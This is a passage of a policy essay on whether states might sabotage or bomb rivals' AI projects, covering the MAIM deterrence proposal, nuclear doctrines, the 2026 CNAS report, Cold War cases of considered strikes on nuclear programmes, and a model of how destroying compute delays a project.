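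Sabotage is said to be easier than defence because a large training run needs chips, power, cooling, sound data and trustworthy staff for months on end. A saboteur needs only one of these to fail, but the owner has to protect them all. Karl Mueller, who is not arguing for MAIM, makes a similar point about defending AI in general. He says that guarding only some weak points may achieve little because the attacker can choose where to strike, and that security measures can slow the work they protect.

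The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other after being hit first. Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return for an act. But MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed, so the leading state gives up its bid because it expects the project to fail.

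MAIM therefore contradicts the view that one state cannot stop a peer. If the theory is correct, Washington and Beijing could each keep the other from reaching superintelligence, even without allies. In practice, they would have to delay the other's project repeatedly, risking retaliation each time.

### The objections, and what MAIM's authors can answer

A government can interrupt a bid for dominance only if it knows that one is under way. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had earlier criticised MAIM with two colleagues from the research organisation RAND, expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify a war. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spies and satellites can reveal a good deal about projects of this size, and that rivals could agree to inspections of their data centres. Spies might find out more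 than satellites about what a data centre is training, but a leader deciding on a missile strike would want stronger evidence than a stolen email. The answer is more convincing for quiet sabotage, because acting on mistaken intelligence would then do less harm.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, and the same RAND author sees no obvious threshold. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja treat a fully automated loop of AI research as the step that rivals most need to deter, but they do not think deterrence has to wait until everybody agrees on a precise line. Most AI work would fall short of that step, which narrows the problem considerably. But companies hand research over to AI a task at a time, and a rival could always claim that a person was still in charge. A clear line would also have a drawback, as Mueller points out,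 because the other side would know how close it could safely go.

Timing makes both problems worse. An attacker that moves early has weak evidence and may be bombing a project that would have failed anyway. If it waits for proof, the new system may already be helping to defend itself, and copies may be running elsewhere. The RAND paper argues that the threat of attack is least likely to deter a side that believes it can finish first. MAIM's best answer is to start early and low on the escalation ladder, so that the attacker never depends on one perfectly timed strike. That requires a sustained campaign against a great power's most closely guarded industry, and each attempt the victim discovered would help it prevent the next.

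Sarah Kreps, also writing in the volume on the AGI race, thinks the long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. MAIM would deliberately prolong that period. If Kreps is right, the proposal's inspections are essential, because without them the standoff would keep both governments guessing for years.

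The last objection concerns retaliation. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that sabotage comes first and that an attacker needs to disable only the project nearest to superintelligence. The number of targets then depends on how concentrated the computing is, which a later section discusses. But even a small strike would invite retaliation against the attacker's own AI industry. Mueller notes in a footnote that a state losing the race might welcome such an exchange, since it would lose less than its rival.

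Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less mutual than its name suggests, because the state that is behind has more reason to start an exchange of attacks and the leader has more to lose. If the attacks escalated to missile strikes, the standoff would also depend on nuclear weapons to limit the fighting, and it is not clear that they would.

### Whether nuclear deterrence covers a data centre

No nuclear power has publicly said that it would use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on its AI projects. The major powers do have general policies on responding to non-nuclear attacks, and some of these policies allow nuclear use in more circumstances than others.

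American policy is deliberately flexible. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that Washington might consider using nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear strategic attack, including one on civilian infrastructure. The 2022 review was narrower. It said that the fundamental role of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, but it kept them in reserve for a small range of other attacks with strategic effects. The Atlantic Council's *A five pillar plan to deter strategic attacks* (2025) advises the Pentagon to stay flexible to deter high-consequence non-nuclear attacks, and to make sure that American society could keep functioning under one.

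China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response even if conventional missiles destroyed every data centre in China. But the US Defense Department has judged, in its reports on the Chinese military, that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that endangered its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike.

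Russia, a nuclear peer of the United States but not a leading AI power, has the most explicit list of conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its 2024 doctrine allows their use against conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity, or after attacks on important state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

A missile campaign across a whole AI industry could fit the wording of the American and Russian doctrines and would severely test China's promise. Corrupting a training run would fall outside all three countries' doctrines. The doctrines give little guidance on the destruction of one or two large campuses, which falls between these extremes. Mueller is sure that attacks below some threshold have little or no chance of bringing a nuclear response, but equally sure that nobody can say exactly where that threshold lies, including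 the attacker and quite possibly the victim.

He also points out that crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take more than a few small strikes with low casualties, and that the same is largely true of China's. Destroying more of a peer's computing causes a longer delay but makes the peer more likely to treat the attack as a strategic one. A small attack is safer but gains less time, and repeating it adds to the risk. Nuclear weapons therefore protect an AI industry as a whole much better than they protect any one building.

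This dilemma is less severe if computing is concentrated. If a single campus held most of a country's frontier training, one strike might be small enough to stay below the threshold and still large enough to matter. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people, but Mueller notes that a state could instead put likely targets near civilians to make its threat of escalation more believable. Remote sites would make a crisis less deadly, but they would also weaken the deterrent against attacking.

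A nuclear response is the worst possibility, but the victim could also fire conventional missiles at the attacker's data centres, cut off its trade or launch cyberattacks on its power grid. Mueller thinks a state that threatens to punish an attacker needs to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry, for the reason given in his chess comparison. Threats of greater harm are less believable, because carrying them out would raise the risk for the state that made them.

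### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller mainly examines how a government building AGI can persuade its rivals not to attack. He sorts the options into three approaches and expects real strategies to mix them.

| Approach | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Air defences, concealment, spare capacity | The owner pays in advance and must cover many weak points |
| Threaten | Military or economic retaliation | Rivals may doubt a costly threat or expect to stay anonymous |
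| Reassure | Openness, shared technology, limits on one's own power | Promises can lapse and suspicion is slow to fade |

Protection has the advantage of not depending on what anyone promises to do later. It is less effective when an attack takes few resources, because a rival with little to lose may attack even if it will probably fail. Hacking takes far fewer resources than invading. Mueller adds that protection can include destroying the rival's means of attack before it uses them, which would itself be a preventive attack with the usual risks.

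Threats of retaliation work best against large attacks, since nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously. They work poorly against a rival that expects its sabotage to remain hidden, though attacks that are easy to hide also tend to do less damage.

Reassurance addresses the commitment problem most directly, because it is meant to make the future look tolerable to the weaker side. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that began a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they were about to lose the race decisively. Washington could offer joint development or more openness, or even leave its AI infrastructure exposed so that Beijing could punish bad behaviour. Mueller thinks the most reliable benefits are those that continue only while both sides behave well. He doubts that reassurance will achieve much soon, but warns against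 assuming that the two countries' hostility is permanent.

These approaches can conflict. A country cannot both hide its data centres to protect them and reveal them to reassure a rival. Some measures, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks, avoid this conflict because they make a country harder to hurt without making it more threatening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a policy around this kind of resilience. The policy is meant to get the United States through the transition without a disaster, however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

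### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whatever its real power, so Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate its power if its rival is nervous. The American government would struggle to follow this advice because companies and investors have much more influence over how AGI is portrayed, and dramatic predictions help them raise money.

Burdette and Demelash set out a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply it to three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to go to war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

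This second result may seem surprising, since the state that is behind has more to fear. The commitment problem suggests some reasons for it. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, while one that is behind is reacting to a forecast. The leader may also think AGI improves its chances of winning or protects it from retaliation, and its rivals have no such confidence. By the time they can be sure they need to attack, their best moment to do so may have passed.

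The same research also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI concludes from it that the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect very powerful AI. People who advise governments may therefore make an attack more likely if they explain how much AI could change the balance of power, but if they keep quiet, leaders may be unprepared for something important. The newsletter's author does not think the case for informing leaders is airtight.

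A preventive attack would appeal only to a leader who believed that AI will be powerful, that the rival will use its advantage harshly, that an attack would gain useful time, and that the retaliation would be bearable. A leader who accepted Fearon's argument would probably reject the belief that the rival will use its advantage harshly, and one who took nuclear escalation seriously would not expect the retaliation to be bearable. Several mistakes or unusual facts would therefore have to coincide, which supports the view that the risk is low. This reasoning is less reassuring in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. If the two countries were already fighting, even a government that had never planned a preventive attack would be tempted to strike data centres.

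### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

The idea moved further into public debate on 27 August 2026, when the Washington think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*. CNAS assumes, but does not predict, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers four phases, from both countries pursuing it to both having it. One country might consider attacking in the two middle phases, when the other is close to AGI or has it alone.

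TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's controversial passages. The state that is behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The final option is missiles and bombs, which the report calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, adds the report's warning that bombing would cross an important threshold in relations between the two countries, but says the report does not work out how China would probably respond. That is a serious gap, because whether the option is worth having depends on China's response.

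On intervention, CNAS formally recommends only the rehearsal mentioned earlier, which is more modest than the headlines. It also advises officials to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with Beijing that include AGI. Its analysis gives little support to an early attack. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. A preventive strike on a country that was not really trying to build AGI would be a disastrous mistake.

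Jacob Stokes, the lead author and a former White House official, went further at an online event about the report, saying that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures such as strikes on data centres. This is a sensible question to ask before a crisis, though MAIM's critics think it has no good answer. But a foreign government could easily interpret it as the start of planning for such measures.

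Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated the report and the remarks as one proposal and accused those behind it of advocating war. The newspaper said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism, and stressed that CNAS has close ties to the American government. It also reported that Stokes had acknowledged the danger of escalation. The article called for international cooperation on AI but offered no specific plan.

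On retaliation, the newspaper said only that China and the United States are nuclear powers and that the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration". A state newspaper does not set nuclear policy, and an open nuclear threat would have contradicted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The hint lets China keep that promise while leaving the United States unsure how far it applies. By Mueller's reasoning, this vagueness might deter an attacker better than a clear threshold would, because the attacker cannot tell how much damage it could do without provoking retaliation.

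## History: nuclear programmes that stronger powers considered attacking

Governments have faced a similar decision about rivals' nuclear programmes. The United States had reason to attack the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949 and the Chinese programme in 1963 and 1964, and the Soviet Union threatened China's in 1969. Neither country attacked. Declassified documents show much of what US officials thought they could achieve and what they feared, but Soviet officials' reasoning is harder to establish.

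### The Soviet programme, 1945–1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to use force to keep it that way. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. President Truman's government never adopted the idea.

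The American nuclear monopoly was a smaller military advantage than it sounds. The American stockpile held only 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, while the Soviet army was large enough to overrun much of western Europe. Most American bombers could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad, so a preventive war would have needed the consent of Britain or other allies. American intelligence knew very little about where the Soviet bomb plants were or how far work on them had progressed. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for one.

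Without the plants' locations, the United States could not have limited itself to a raid on the bomb programme. It would have had to fight a general war against Soviet cities and industry. In May 1949, six officers from the three armed services estimated what bombing on that scale would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the opening air offensive in the American war plan of the time, which called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. The plan was for a war that Moscow had started, but a preventive war would have relied on the same bombers and bombs, so the estimate is a reasonable guide to what such a war might have accomplished. It may even be optimistic, since the officers assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target.

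They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 percent, but not permanently. The bombing would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control over the population, and most Soviet citizens would become more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would slow them later.

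Harmon and colleagues thought atomic bombing was the only way to do rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and they wanted as many bombs as possible ready for early use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, planned to tell the Secretary of Defense that they broadly agreed, but that Soviet industry would take considerable time to recover. So even the people who most valued the weapon expected a long war after the bombing.

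NSC-68, the US government's main Cold War strategy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it morally repugnant and partly because it would probably not make Moscow give in. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by then, but people in Washington kept discussing preventive war until the Eisenhower administration formally ruled it out in late 1954. This suggests that a rival's first nuclear weapons protect it less than its later ones do.

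### The Chinese programme, 1963–1964

By 1963 the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons, while China had none and could not strike American cities. These conditions seemed as favourable as any for a strong state to halt a rival's programme alone without unacceptable consequences.

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme. One of President Kennedy's officials recalled him musing that an anonymous aeroplane could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable.

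That April the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air attacks, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. In his covering note, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic because China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it. He also warned of a strong prospect of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone. In December the Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing of the nuclear sites. The plan required many flights, which Burr and Richelson think is probably why the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

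Kennedy hoped to reduce the risk by enlisting the Soviet Union, which was quarrelling openly with China. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether air strikes led to escalation or to a quick Chinese retreat. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, without success. In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He played down the quarrel and said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Kennedy had even been willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, but his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

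Taiwan was much keener. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed commando raids, with the United States supplying transport and technical help. Kennedy did not want a repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. He asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without the Chinese shooting them down. The two governments set up a group to study the idea.

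#### What American intelligence got wrong

The Americans had satellites and spy planes over China by then, but they misinterpreted what they saw. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, so they mistook the Baotou plant for a plutonium reactor. It actually made uranium compounds for enrichment, which took place at Lanzhou. The Americans had photographed the Lanzhou plant, but they calculated that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages that weapons-grade uranium required.

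Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. In late August CIA analysts saw that a test site was almost ready, yet they predicted that China would not test until after the end of the year because it lacked the plutonium. China tested on 16 October. American scientists learned that the bomb had used uranium only when they examined the radioactive debris. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running, and the attackers might have believed for months that they had succeeded.

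#### Robert Johnson's case against an attack

Despite the talk of force, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to study an attack on China's nuclear sites in detail. He finished in April 1964 and found that destroying the sites completely would take too many American bombing missions. He also found that Taiwan could not mount its own air raid and that the CIA had no suitable agents in China. A team of 100 saboteurs dropped from the air could badly damage one plant but not destroy it, and near-simultaneous raids on several plants would be hard to manage.

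If an attack succeeded, it would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and much of the world would blame the United States for an unprovoked attack.

Robert Johnson had already questioned whether the delay was worth much. In a study completed the year before, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. He thought China's leaders wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack and would remain cautious once they had it. Kennedy put a very high value on a year's delay (v in the cost condition set out earlier), while Robert Johnson put a low value on it. If v is low, even a five-year delay would not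 justify a serious risk of war.

Bundy thought one summary of Robert Johnson's work played the issue down too much. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected to Johnson's work on two grounds. He argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, and he thought Johnson had given too little weight to the effect on other countries that might want a bomb.

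On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's chief advisers decided that it would be better to let China's nuclear test happen than to attack alone and without provocation, and Johnson agreed. They left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for some other reason, or of acting jointly with Moscow. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sounded out the Soviet ambassador again, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. Johnson was running on a peace platform in a presidential election only weeks away, but Burr and Richelson say that nobody can tell how much this influenced him.

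After the test, the United States used trade controls to keep advanced equipment from the Chinese programme, and it reassured its allies. China did not launch the kind of aggression Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, but restraint also had a downside. Robert Johnson had thought one advantage of attacking was that India would lose its immediate reason to build a bomb, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

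### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years after its first nuclear test, China had only a rudimentary nuclear force and shared a border with a hostile Soviet Union. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) puts Soviet strength in the border areas at 27 to 34 divisions, or 270,000 to 290,000 men. The Soviet forces had tanks, aircraft and mobile nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles. China had about 59 divisions there, but they were lightly armed.

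The crisis began on 2 March 1969, when about 300 Chinese soldiers hid on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and ambushed Soviet border guards. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) reports that about 50 Soviet soldiers died. Mao seems to have wanted to warn Moscow against bullying China, but Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression. Most scholars think the Soviet side started the larger battle that followed on 15 March. Over the next few months, Moscow offered talks while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities.

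On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Washington had itself asked Moscow about the Chinese programme in 1963. The State Department told President Nixon that Davydov's question was a curiosity and that it thought an attack less likely than not. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, disagreed, saying the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing reactions to a real plan, or both.

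Moscow may therefore never have intended to attack, so it is uncertain whether it ever decided against doing so. If it did plan an attack, it probably knew more about some of the targets than the Americans had in 1964, because Soviet engineers had helped design parts of the Chinese programme before Moscow withdrew its aid. American specialists doubted that Moscow would attack the nuclear sites, because doing so could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. They thought a punitive strike along the border was more likely, and believed that Moscow and Beijing both wanted to avoid a full-scale war.

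Gerson argues that Chinese leaders had little confidence in their nuclear weapons and relied instead on the country's enormous manpower and its readiness for a long conventional war to deter a Soviet attack. Premier Zhou Enlai told a Pakistani visitor that such an attack would lead to a war that would "know no boundaries". Although a superpower could bomb a few nuclear plants in a day, it could not easily end a land war with the world's most populous country.

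Moscow did not get American help. William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, thought a limited war between the two communist powers would be no disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of China's bomb. But academic advisers to the State Department warned that a Soviet attack could strengthen Mao and destabilise Asia and Europe, and urged the government to avoid any appearance of collusion. Theatrum Belli's *Le conflit sino-soviétique de 1969*, a French study of the crisis, denies that an American threat made Moscow back down, but accepts that limited Soviet nuclear strikes were a real danger.

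On 27 August the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a possible attack. China's leaders had dismissed earlier Soviet threats, but they took this one seriously and soon agreed to negotiate. They then feared that the talks were a cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October they had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The talks opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, but the two sides did not reach a conclusive settlement for more than a decade (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet*, 2023).

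The Soviet threats had brought China to the negotiating table over a border. China kept its nuclear weapons and went on developing them.

### Why the attacks did not happen

Several causes of restraint were at work in each case, and their importance varied.

| Cause | Soviet programme, 1945–49 | Chinese programme, 1963–64 | Chinese programme, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that an attack would work | Strong: bombing would not force a surrender | Strong: a few years' delay at best | Likely, judging by American estimates |
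| Fear of a wider war | Strong: the Soviet army could advance in Europe | Strong if the United States acted alone | Probably the main cause |
| Poor intelligence | Strong: few known targets | Moderate: officials knew of gaps but not of their worst mistakes | Little evidence |
| Moral or domestic objection | Moderate | Moderate: world opinion and an election | Little evidence |
| Belief that the threat was tolerable | Weak | Strong by 1964 | Weak |

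The entries for 1969 are mostly inferences from American documents, so they deserve less confidence than the others.

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why the first two programmes were not attacked, because the Soviet Union had no bomb before August 1949 and China had none before October 1964. The Soviet case still gives the argument about peers some support. The losses from attacking a very large country with a powerful army would have been too great even when only the attacker had nuclear weapons. If the United States could not have stopped the Soviet programme in the late 1940s without unacceptable losses, it is hard to see how it could stop a similar rival that also had a secure second strike.

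The American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear programme gives much less support. China was weak, and Washington held back largely because it came to see a Chinese bomb as tolerable. If Kennedy had lived and kept his earlier view, he might have ordered an attack, and he would have given the same obstacles less weight. Johnson's restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it were convinced that a rival's success would be a catastrophe.

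China in 1969 is the only one of the three targets that already had nuclear weapons. A superpower held back from attacking it, which fits the argument, but China's small arsenal was far from a secure second strike, and its leaders did not trust it. The ambush on Zhenbao also fits the argument poorly, because China attacked the forces of a nuclear superpower, and Gerson finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on its decision. The immediate military response was limited to the border. Small attacks on a nuclear-armed state are therefore possible, which matters for sabotage and other actions short of a missile strike. However, the Chinese leaders who ordered the ambush did not foresee that they would flee their capital by the autumn.

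### What happened when states did attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and used statistical models to find out what made this more likely. A state was more likely to do either if it had already fought the other country, if the other government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. They concluded that governments will accept serious consequences when they feel sufficiently threatened by a particular country getting the bomb.

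That conclusion suggests that severe consequences for the attacker may not be enough to prevent an attack on an AI project. The United States and China fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and Americans regard China's government as highly autocratic. However, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Their results show how fear affects a government's willingness to attack such a country, but not how much more fear it would take to attack one that could retaliate with hundreds of warheads.

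Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) found that attacks on nuclear programmes could gain time but had a mixed record. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor without losing a plane. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a more determined secret weapons programme, which the 1991 Gulf War then interrupted. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which Syria did not rebuild. An attack can therefore end a project or push it into secrecy, depending on how much the owner wants the weapon and whether it has the means to continue.

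In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model when prevention makes sense. They start from the commitment problem but point out that a state chooses whether to arm, and has little reason to do so if its rival is sure to notice and attack. In their model, war happens because the rival cannot tell whether the state is arming, so it may attack on suspicion and be wrong. They apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

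In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), Debs and Monteiro argue that a state that wants nuclear weapons is likely to get them only if it is strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacker in a preventive war, or if a powerful ally protects it. This fits the Soviet Union after 1945. Their argument also implies that rivals are least likely to attack states strong enough to count as their peers.

#### Why past successes say little about peers

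The record of attacks has a selection problem. Governments tend to attack the nuclear programmes they expect to be able to stop and leave the others alone, so most attacks on record were against weak states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cause a long delay 80 percent of the time against a weak state and 20 percent against a strong one. If governments attack only weak states, historians will find a success rate of 80 percent. A leader who used that figure to plan an attack on a strong state would overestimate the chance of success by a factor of four. Collecting more cases would not help, because they would also be attacks on weak states.

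Fuhrmann and Kreps' conclusion about costs makes it conceivable that a badly frightened government would attack regardless of the odds. If so, the record will include some hard targets too. But it contains no peacetime strike on a great power's nuclear programme. The closest evidence is what officials wrote before deciding against one, and officials who want to avoid a war have a reason to stress the difficulties.

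Iran is a recent example of a weaker target. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, after Israel had badly damaged its air defences. Although Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not defend its airspace, the Pentagon estimated the following month that the attacks had set the programme back by one to two years, probably closer to two. International inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. The two countries attacked Iran again in 2026.

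### How far the comparison with AI goes

The intelligence failure of 1964 is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI. American analysts could photograph the Chinese plants, but they expected China to follow the route of earlier nuclear powers and so misjudged which plant mattered. A government watching a rival's AI project could similarly concentrate on the largest data centre while the most important advance came from better algorithms or a smaller site. Debs and Monteiro's argument about uncertainty also applies, since a government that cannot tell what a rival's data centre is for may attack it on suspicion.

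Kennedy called the Chinese threat intolerable before anyone had studied in detail what China could do with a few bombs, and the study that followed made an attack look much less attractive. Today's governments could order the equivalent work on AI before a crisis, but they might not find it as reassuring. Robert Johnson could compare the two countries' forces and work out who could destroy whom because the effects of nuclear weapons were well known by 1964, but nobody can yet make that comparison for superintelligence.

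The danger from AI may also grow faster. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no missile able to reach most of the United States until the early 1980s, so Washington had many years to adjust. If AI that does AI research advanced as quickly as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a government that waited to see how its rival behaved might not have that time. Delaying a rival by even two years could then matter far more than it would have in 1964. This is the best reason to doubt that leaders would show the same restraint again.

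A nuclear test also gave governments clear evidence of a rival's progress. Within days of China's first test, the Americans knew that China had a working bomb and what it was made of. An AI project might never produce a comparable event, which would make an attack harder to time and its results harder to judge.

An attack on a rival's AI project would be harder in one important respect than anything in this record. Washington could for a time have attacked the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programme without risking nuclear retaliation from the target. Neither the United States nor China can now attack the other's AI project without that risk, because both had nuclear weapons long before they had advanced AI.

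In all three cases, a stronger power considered attacking a weaker one. If China were behind in AI, it would be the weaker side trying to stop the stronger, which none of these cases resembles. The nearest parallel is Zhenbao, where China used a small attack to warn the more powerful Soviet Union and within eight months was preparing for nuclear war.

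## Models and observations: how long destroying compute would delay a project

In 1964 Robert Johnson expected an attack on China's nuclear plants to delay its bomb by four or five years. The nearest equivalent for AI is a 2026 model in *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which concludes that destroying a rival's compute would delay superintelligence by very roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before the project succeeded, no version of the model gave a delay of more than three years. Even that delay would require destroying several dozen targets.

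One researcher built the model, mostly from other people's forecasts, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But the code is public, and the main results follow from arithmetic that is easy to check.

### How the model works

The model starts with a target for the amount of effective compute a project needs to build the system its rival fears. Effective compute combines the number of chips with the quality of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half as many calculations, each chip does the work of two. The model's targets correspond to milestones that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses for a superhuman AI researcher and for superintelligence.

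The author then works out when a country would reach the target if nobody attacked it. The growth of the world's compute comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean. Each country's share, and how its chips are spread between sites, come from datasets by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress estimates how much extra compute improves algorithms, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Finally, the author removes some of the country's compute on a chosen date and calculates how much later it reaches the target.

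| Attack | What it destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sites | 50 to 90 percent of the rival's existing compute | Little delay |
| Chip supply | The few plants that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Both together | Existing compute and future supply | A similar peak, but later attacks still work |
| Sustained attack | Both, and then 90 percent of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

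In the sustained attack, the rival loses new chips both before and after they are made. If the loss of factories prevents 90 of every 100 planned chips from being made, and bombing destroys nine of the remaining ten, the rival ends up with one. That is close to a real stoppage while the attack lasts, but the attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear-armed country month after month.

### Why the losses wash out

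Destroying 90 percent of a country's compute achieves little because compute has been growing so fast that most of what the country will have in two years has not been built yet.

If a hypothetical country has one unit of compute and triples its compute every year, it will have three units after one year and nine after two. Suppose an attack destroys 0.9 units at the start, but new deliveries continue as planned. After one year, the country has 2.1 units. It would have reached that level in about eight months without the attack, so it is only about four months behind. After two years, it has 8.1 units instead of nine and is about five weeks behind.

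Chip factories change the result because destroying them stops the deliveries. If f is the share of existing compute that the attack destroys, s is the share of planned deliveries that still arrive, and g is the factor by which compute was growing each year, the country's compute after t years is

S = (1 − f) + s(gᵗ − 1)

and the number of years it is behind schedule is

t − ln S / ln g

The table uses g = 3 and assumes that each attack destroys 90 percent of its target and that the factories are still out of action after two years.

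| Time since the attack | Data centres only | Factories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 months behind | 5 months behind | 25 months behind |
| 1 year | 4 months behind | 10 months behind | 25 months behind |
| 2 years | 1 month behind | 18 months behind | 25 months behind |

An attack on data centres does most of its damage at once, and the country then catches up, whereas an attack on factories does little at first but the shortfall grows every month. An attack on both leaves the country with a tenth of the compute it would have had, and it stays about two years behind until somebody rebuilds the factories.

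These figures cover chips alone, and better algorithms shorten the delay. If algorithms also became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and losing nine-tenths of the chips would delay the project by about 13 months instead of 25. In one of the author's examples, an AI system needs ten billion times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The author expects hardware to supply at most a thousandfold increase by 2030, so algorithms have to supply the rest. Ten billion is ten factors of ten, and destroying 90 percent of the chips removes one of them.

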